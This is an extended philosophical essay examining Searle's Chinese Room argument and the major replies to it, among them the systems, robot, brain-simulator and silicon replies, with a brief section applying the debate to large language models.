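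McCarthy replied that he had never meant to include telephones, light switches and calculators. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so best expresses what someone knows about it. For example, a parent might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child can then predict what will happen without learning how the thermostat works.

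McCarthy also wanted a formal theory of belief, which has to cover simple cases as well as interesting ones. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count empty sets and sets of one thing, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be a bad one.

This is a good reason to talk about thermostats as having beliefs, but being useful doesn't make such talk literally true. Searle made the same point by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. *Intrinsic intentionality* belongs to actual mental states. When Searle says that Jimmy Carter believes he can win the election, he is making a claim about Carter's mind that is either true or false. *Observer-relative intentionality* is what people ascribe to things that have no mental states. The German sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining, but it has no thoughts about the weather, and its meaning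 depends entirely on the intentionality of the people who use it. Searle puts thermostats, cars and computers in the same group as the sentence, since they only serve people's purposes.

The distinction is clear as Searle applies it to sentences and people, but a critic can accept it and still ask why a computer running the right program belongs with the sentences. A sentence on a page does nothing until someone reads it, whereas a thermostat switches off the furnace whether or not anyone is watching. A program that met Sloman and Croucher's conditions would have states that influenced one another and guided what it did next. Searle replies that functions are always observer-relative too, and he calls functionalism "an entire system erected on the failure to see this distinction". But functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, which don't depend on an observer, even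 if describing them as functions does.

In his later letter, McCarthy argued that observers also have little choice about which beliefs and goals to ascribe to a system. Suppose a scientist could inspect the memory of a program that held long conversations in Chinese, and could explain its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. McCarthy thought a substantially different set was as unlikely to explain the behaviour equally well as all the air in a room was to collect at one end. He wrote that it was then optional to say that the system "really has" those beliefs.

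Searle had answered this sort of argument in 1980, in reply to Pylyshyn. He said that what matters is whether the system has any intrinsic intentionality for the ascription to match, not how much freedom the observer has. "Es regnet" supports him, since an observer isn't free to decide that it means "it is snowing", and yet the sentence has no beliefs. So McCarthy's argument can't show that a system has a mind, but Searle's distinction can't show that it lacks one either, because we would first have to know which kind of intentionality the system has.

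The philosopher John Haugeland drew a similar distinction, between original and derivative intentionality, but he thought it depended on how rich a system's "semantic activity" is. Searle objected that his car engine is very active in this sense but has no intentionality, whereas a human infant has intentionality despite being rather inactive. Minsky wanted to give up the everyday concepts. He imagined an earlier thinker insisting that biology must start from the fact that humans have life and locomotives don't, and said that biology succeeded with theories in which "alive" doesn't appear. Searle replied that a future science might replace the concept of belief, but that under the present concept people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

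### "Bits of paper"

In his original article, Searle admitted that he felt embarrassed to answer the systems reply. Its supporters seemed to him to be saying that although a person doesn't understand Chinese, the person together with some "bits of paper" might. Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted the article in their collection *The Mind's I* and criticised this passage in their comments, but they misquoted the phrase five times as "a few slips of paper".

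Searle reviewed *The Mind's I* in The New York Review of Books in April 1982 and accused Hofstadter and Dennett of fabricating a quotation and building their argument on it. In June, the magazine printed a letter from Dennett and a reply from Searle. Dennett apologised for the mistake but said that no other word of their argument needed to change. He thought that both "bits" and "slips" of paper made the system sound much too small. He suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, since a program that could pass any Turing test would be far grander than any yet written.

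Searle had told Dennett in a letter that no amount of paper would make a difference, because paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said it did, and that the claim was that the whole system has a power the man lacks. He used the same point against Searle's remark in 1980 that it is as odd to say "I understand English; my brain doesn't" as to say "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't". Dennett said that Searle had chosen his verb well, because with "enjoy" in place of "digest" the example would support the opposite conclusion, since a person enjoys a pizza but no part of the person does.

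Searle replied that he had never denied that a whole can have properties its parts lack. Water is liquid, for example, although its individual molecules aren't. He asked how the system, however large, could attach any meaning to the symbols. Its size doesn't explain this, and Dennett's letter offers no other explanation. But in asking this, Searle gave up the simple inference that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. He wrote that the point of the memorising case was that "from syntax alone you don't get semantics", which is the claim his critics were asking him to prove.

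### Two minds in one head

Later philosophers developed McCarthy's two-person picture into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply. Its supporters say that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system, much as one games console can run two characters with different abilities. Supporters of the original systems reply say instead that the system itself understands.

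The philosopher David Cole pointed out that Searle says little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered questions about other people's meals, but a program that could pass a demanding Turing test would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers wouldn't give Searle's height or opinions, and his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them. Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so we should expect Searle not to understand Chinese.

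Cole also imagined a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language reflect a different set of memories and include a denial of knowing the other language. He argued that two minds with incompatible traits can't both be identical with the system that runs them, so neither is.

The second example proves less than the first. A novelist could answer letters in the name of two characters who have never heard of each other without creating two new minds. So the Korean case shows whose understanding it would be if there were any, but it can't show that there is any. This is still enough to answer the memorising case, because Searle has to rule out the other minds. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to exclude "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

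The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds such minds too implausible to take seriously. He imagines dividing the calculation among the whole population of India, and doubts that this would produce a disembodied understanding without affecting the consciousness of anyone taking part. In 1984 Cole had described a case that casts doubt on such intuitions. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that their squirting chemicals at one another was producing someone who understood English.

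## Better programs, robots and simulated brains: does adding something help?

Many of Searle's critics agreed that neither the man with his rule book nor Schank's computer understood the stories, but they thought a machine could understand if it had what the room lacked. Some proposed a better program, others a body with eyes and hands, and others a simulation of a working brain.

### A better program

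In a section of his response headed "Wait till next year", Searle answered commentators who thought that Schank's program was too simple and that better ones would escape the objection. He counted the philosopher William Lycan, the psychologist Bruce Bridgeman, Block, Dennett, Schank, Sloman and Croucher among them. Searle replied that his objection applied to every program. When Lycan said that the man in the room was using the wrong programs, Searle asked him to name the right ones, so that the man could run those and provide another counterexample.

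Puccetti, who agreed with Searle, applied the argument to chess, where good programs already existed. He imagined a man from Chad who knows nothing about the game, sitting at a console that shows only letters, numbers and the words WHITE and BLACK. The man presses P-K4, and the console lists possible continuations with a score for each. He follows an instruction to reject any that score below +1, and plays well without knowing that he is playing a game.

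Puccetti also pointed to a weakness in CHESS 4.5, the most successful program of the time. In one simple endgame, it had to search three half-moves ahead to find that its king could capture a lone pawn. In a tournament it would have searched about twelve half-moves ahead, because it couldn't detect that the game was bound to be a draw. This evidence no longer holds, since programmers could fix the weakness and chess programs now beat every human player. Puccetti's argument about the man at the console is stronger because it doesn't depend on the program playing badly.

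Searle attributed to Dennett the view that a big or complex enough computer would acquire intentionality as a by-product. He answered that strong AI instead claims that intentionality is nothing more than running the right program. Someone can agree that no program is a mind and still expect machines that run very elaborate programs to have minds. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't refute this view, just as it doesn't refute the systems reply.

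### Language models

In 1980 Searle was "not even sure" that anyone could write a program that gave the right answers about Chinese stories. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now routinely give such answers. They compute each word by arithmetic on billions of numbers. A person with enough time and paper could do the same arithmetic without knowing Chinese, so if Searle's argument works against Schank's program, it works against these models too.

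In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that large language models literally understand, believe and intend. They start from what the models do, such as answering questions, and take that description literally. Searle would object that the man in the Chinese Room also seems to answer questions, though he doesn't understand Chinese.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the model uses some of the same internal states for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, so it does more than match one Chinese character to another. But Searle could reply that these states are only more symbols, which a person could compute by hand without knowing what they stood for.

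The neuroscientist Anil Seth's view is closer to Searle's. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, and that computation may not be enough for it. His argument counts against understanding in language models only if understanding requires consciousness.

### A computer with eyes and limbs

People at Yale suggested to Searle putting the computer inside a robot. A television camera would let the robot "see", and its arms and legs would let it walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. These people thought such a robot, unlike Schank's computer, would really understand.

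The robot reply addresses a real gap in the original case. Nothing about the four signs on the restaurant card ties them to a meal, and they could equally stand for the floors of a building. If the man received ▢ only when a camera detected someone eating, the floor reading would no longer fit.

Searle first answered that anyone who gives the robot reply has already abandoned strong AI, because they have added causal relations with the world to the program. This is true of strong AI as he defines it. But he needs a separate argument against the more modest view that the right program understands when it runs in the right kind of robot.

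Searle then imagines the man inside the robot. The man gets more Chinese symbols and more rules in English for matching them. He doesn't know that some of the symbols come from the robot's camera, or that some of those he hands out control its motors. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arm. Searle concludes that neither the man nor the robot has the relevant mental states, and that the robot just moves as a result of its wiring and program.

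The robot case shows that the camera makes no difference to the man, who still has only shapes to work with. But the man can't tell whether it makes a difference to the robot. Searle's conclusion about the robot therefore has the same weakness as his conclusion about the system in the memorising case.

Bridgeman thought that the man would soon learn what was going on if he had information "with a known relationship to the outside world". Searle agreed, but the man would then have more than a program, and according to strong AI the program should be enough.

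### Fodor and the egg foo yung symbol

Fodor's commentary had the title "Searle on what only brains can do". In Searle's summary of it, Fodor agrees that running a program isn't sufficient for intentionality, but thinks that the right causal links between the symbols and things in the world would be. Searle replied with a dilemma about egg foo yung, a kind of omelette. Suppose that the omelette itself causes its symbol to appear in the room:

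- If the man doesn't learn from this what the symbol means, the causal link has added nothing to its interpretation.
- If he does learn what it means, the link matters only because it has produced a thought in him, and this thought is something more than the symbol and its cause.

According to Searle, Fodor's only answer was that the man's failure to learn shows that we haven't yet found the right kind of link, and Fodor couldn't say what the right kind was. Searle said it was any kind that produced intentional content in the agent, such as a visual experience, a memory or a belief.

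Searle is right that "the right kind of link" explains very little until someone describes it. But the dilemma assumes that a thought about egg foo yung must be something more than the link, which causal theorists deny. Pylyshyn mentioned the view, associated with the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that a symbol refers to something because of its causal connection with certain past events. Speakers don't need to know about the connection. A child who has heard of Cicero only as "some Roman" can ask when Cicero was born, and the question is about Cicero because the name reached the child through a long series of speakers.

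But the child can already think and talk. The theory explains why the question is about Cicero and not some other Roman, but it doesn't explain how the child came to have thoughts at all. Fodor needs causal links to explain both, and Searle has good reason to doubt that they can.

Fodor and Dennett also objected to Searle's claim that causes inside the head are what matter for intentionality. Searle answered with an example. When he sees a tree, light from it reaches his eyes, neurons fire, and he has a visual experience. If the same things happened in his brain with no tree there, he would have exactly the same experience, but it would be a hallucination. He thought that even a brain in a vat could have all his present mental states, though most of its beliefs would be false.

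The example is persuasive for someone who has spent years among trees. It is less clear that a brain that had never had contact with the world could think about trees, and supporters of the robot reply can say it couldn't.

In Dennett's version of the robot reply, as Searle retells it, the robot is the man's own body. Searle answered with the example of passing the salt, in which the man watches what his hands do. He added that one could also describe the case so that the man had no way of attaching meanings to the symbols, even though they controlled his body. He would then never learn Chinese, just as if he were back inside the robot. The variant shows how much contact with the world can teach someone who already perceives and thinks, but it can't show that such contact would give a machine thoughts.

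### Water pipes and a demon

People at Berkeley and MIT suggested a program that would simulate a brain rather than store information about restaurants. It would reproduce the sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker's brain as she read a Chinese story and answered questions about it. They asked whether denying that the machine understood the story would also mean denying that the speaker did.

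Searle found this an odd proposal from believers in strong AI. He had thought their basic idea was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, so nobody would need to study neurons to understand the mind. If AI required knowing how the brain works, he wrote, "we wouldn't bother with AI".

Searle then gave the man a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man checks his English rules to see which valves to open and close. Once he has set them all correctly, the answers come out at the other end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone thinks that the two together might, Searle replies that the man could memorise the layout and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

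This is the memorising case again, and critics who rejected it before can reject it here. But Searle also uses the pipes to explain what he thinks is wrong with simulating a brain. They copy only the order in which neurons fire, which he calls a "formal shadow" of what the brain does. He may be right that the brain's other properties produce thoughts, but the example doesn't establish this, because he has to assume that the pipes understand nothing.

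According to Searle, Hofstadter suggested that a few trillion water pipes might produce consciousness. Searle answered that if they did, it would be because they duplicated the brain's causal powers, not simply because they ran a program. But if engineers ran the same program on pipes, chips and wind machines, and all three became conscious, the program would be the obvious explanation, since the machines would have little else in common.

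Searle answered Smythe's doubt about the man's testimony by imagining someone so "hard wired" with the program that he automatically gave Chinese answers to Chinese questions. Searle said this man still wouldn't understand Chinese and would merely have stopped acting voluntarily. That is easy to believe if the man only recites answers, but it becomes harder to believe as his wiring gets closer to a native speaker's, because her neurons also produce Chinese answers to Chinese questions.

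Haugeland proposed a case that Searle called "genuinely original". In Searle's summary, a thin coating on a Chinese speaker's neurons prevents them from firing, and a demon stimulates the neurons as if they had fired. She still understands Chinese. Haugeland concluded that her neurons lack the right causal powers. The demon has those powers, but he understands only English.

Searle accepted the story but said that her neurons still have the right powers and "just need some help from the demon". If someone had to massage his head to wake him up in the morning, he argued, that wouldn't show that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness. He added a general rule, that a simulation detailed enough to bring about the causes themselves, rather than just a description of them, will bring about their effects too.

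The rule separates the demon, who makes real neurons do their usual work, from the man, who makes water flow in the same pattern. But there are many cases in between. The demon could do the work of one neuron himself and pass its signal to the neighbours, then do the same for a thousand neurons, and finally for every neuron except those that move her mouth. Searle's answer covers the start of this series, when all her neurons are still working. By the end, the demon is doing much the same job as the man with the pipes, and Searle would say that the understanding has gone. He doesn't say at what point it would be lost, or which of the neurons' powers it depends on.

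Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford proposed combining these additions in a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer in its head simulating every synapse. Searle agreed that it would be "irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. The psychologist Howard Rachlin complained that such a robot is "said to think until we find out how it works". He argued that, by the same reasoning, we might as well stop crediting people with intentionality if scientists ever discovered how the human brain worked.

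The other minds reply, from Yale, is that behaviour is our only way of knowing that other people understand, so we should judge computers by their behaviour too. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do.

In the many mansions reply, some people at Berkeley said engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires. Searle had no real objection, but he thought the reply trivialised strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains thought.

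### The causal powers of the brain

Searle's abstract presents the article as an attempt to work out the consequences of two propositions. In simplified wording, these are the first two in the list, and the other three are the consequences:

1. Intentionality in people and animals is a product of the brain, and certain brain processes are sufficient for it.
2. Running a program is never sufficient for intentionality by itself.
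3. The explanation of how the brain produces intentionality can't be that it runs a program.
4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.
5. Nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain.

Searle assumes proposition 1 as an empirical fact and uses the Chinese room to argue for proposition 2. He calls proposition 3 a strict logical consequence of them. This is correct if "the explanation" means the whole explanation. But people often explain an event by something that wasn't sufficient for it. A match can't light without oxygen, but we still say it lit because someone struck it. Pylyshyn complained that Searle hadn't considered whether a formal program might be an essential part of a theory that also covered the senses and how symbols acquire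 their roles. Proposition 3 doesn't exclude such a theory.

Searle calls proposition 4 a "trivial consequence" of proposition 1. That depends on what "causal powers equal to those of the brain" means. If it means only the power to produce intentionality, proposition 4 is trivial, since anything that can produce intentionality has the power to produce it. But if it means the particular physical and chemical powers that brains use, proposition 4 doesn't follow. Aspirin can relieve some headaches, but a drug that works differently may relieve them too.

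Searle seems to intend the trivial meaning. Searle (1990) compared the claim to saying that an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The two engines needn't work in the same way. He also compared mental states to the elasticity of a car tyre, which the tyre's microstructure both causes and embodies, though materials other than rubber can be elastic too.

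In this sense, though, proposition 4 adds almost nothing to proposition 5. Proposition 2 alone implies that nobody can create a mind just by designing programs. The claim that anyone trying to create a mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers then means only that they would have to build something capable of having a mind.

The article sometimes suggests more than this. Searle calls pipes, stones and toilet paper "the wrong kind of stuff" for a mind, and he writes that intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on its biochemistry. Neither statement follows from the five propositions. In his response, he calls it evident that pipes and toilet paper lack the necessary powers, but describes this as "an empirical claim on my part".

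Pylyshyn thought Searle's comparison of intentionality to lactation was misleading, because people define milk by its physics and chemistry. He asked whether Searle took intentionality to be a substance that the brain secretes. Searle replied that he took it to consist of states, processes and events in the brain, not a fluid. He admitted that neither he nor, apparently, anyone else knew how the brain produced them.

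Our inability to imagine how pipes could think is weak evidence that they can't. In *Harnad responds*, Stevan Harnad wrote that he couldn't imagine how a lump of neurons could think either. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly denied that neuroprotein is a more obvious source of intentionality than metal and silicon. We know that brains produce thoughts, but we didn't learn this by looking at what neurons contain.

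Searle also accused believers in strong AI of a kind of dualism. In their view, he argued, what makes something a mind has no essential link to how brains are built, and the same program could run on a machine or even on a "Hegelian world spirit". But many physical things don't depend on one particular material. Clocks have been made with springs, pendulums and quartz crystals, and this doesn't make them partly non-physical. A functionalist can say the same about minds. Searle would need more than the accusation of dualism to show that minds differ from clocks in this respect.

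### Could silicon do it?

Pylyshyn, one of the article's sharpest critics, had secured it for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1979 as associate editor, according to the journal's editor, Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*. In his commentary, Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the cells of someone's brain, each programmed to keep the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He thought that if Searle was right, this person would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as before, but would eventually stop meaning anything by it.

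Searle replied that Pylyshyn had misstated his argument. Searle had offered no proof that a system of chips couldn't have intentionality, and he regarded whether it could as an empirical question. Silicon might turn out to be able to do the electrochemical work of damaged brain tissue. He denied only that the chips would have intentionality just because they ran the right program. He left the same question open for Martians with brains made of different stuff, and for artificial minds based on other chemical principles.

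Searle called the claim about silicon "testable", but Pylyshyn's case makes it hard to see what the test would be. The chips send the same signals as the original cells, so the patient will say that he still understands English whether he does or not. Searle's advice to always insist on the first-person point of view doesn't help here, because a patient who had lost all understanding couldn't notice the loss or tell anyone about it.

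Marshall asked how Searle would know that he had built a silicon mind unless he had an abstract description of what it shared with a human one. Rorty suspected that the brain's "secret powers" would become harder to find each time someone proposed a new model of how the brain worked. Searle answered a similar complaint from the commentator Menzel by saying that he wasn't looking for a criterion of the mental, and that he knew what mental states were partly because he had them. This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks what a mind is, but it provides no way to test whether a chip has one.

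Searle's remarks about animals come closest to a method for telling what has a mind. He says we find it natural to credit dogs and monkeys with minds because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. Marshall thought this resemblance was a weak basis for such an important conclusion. It would also be useless for judging a silicon brain, which would be made of different stuff whether or not it had a mind.
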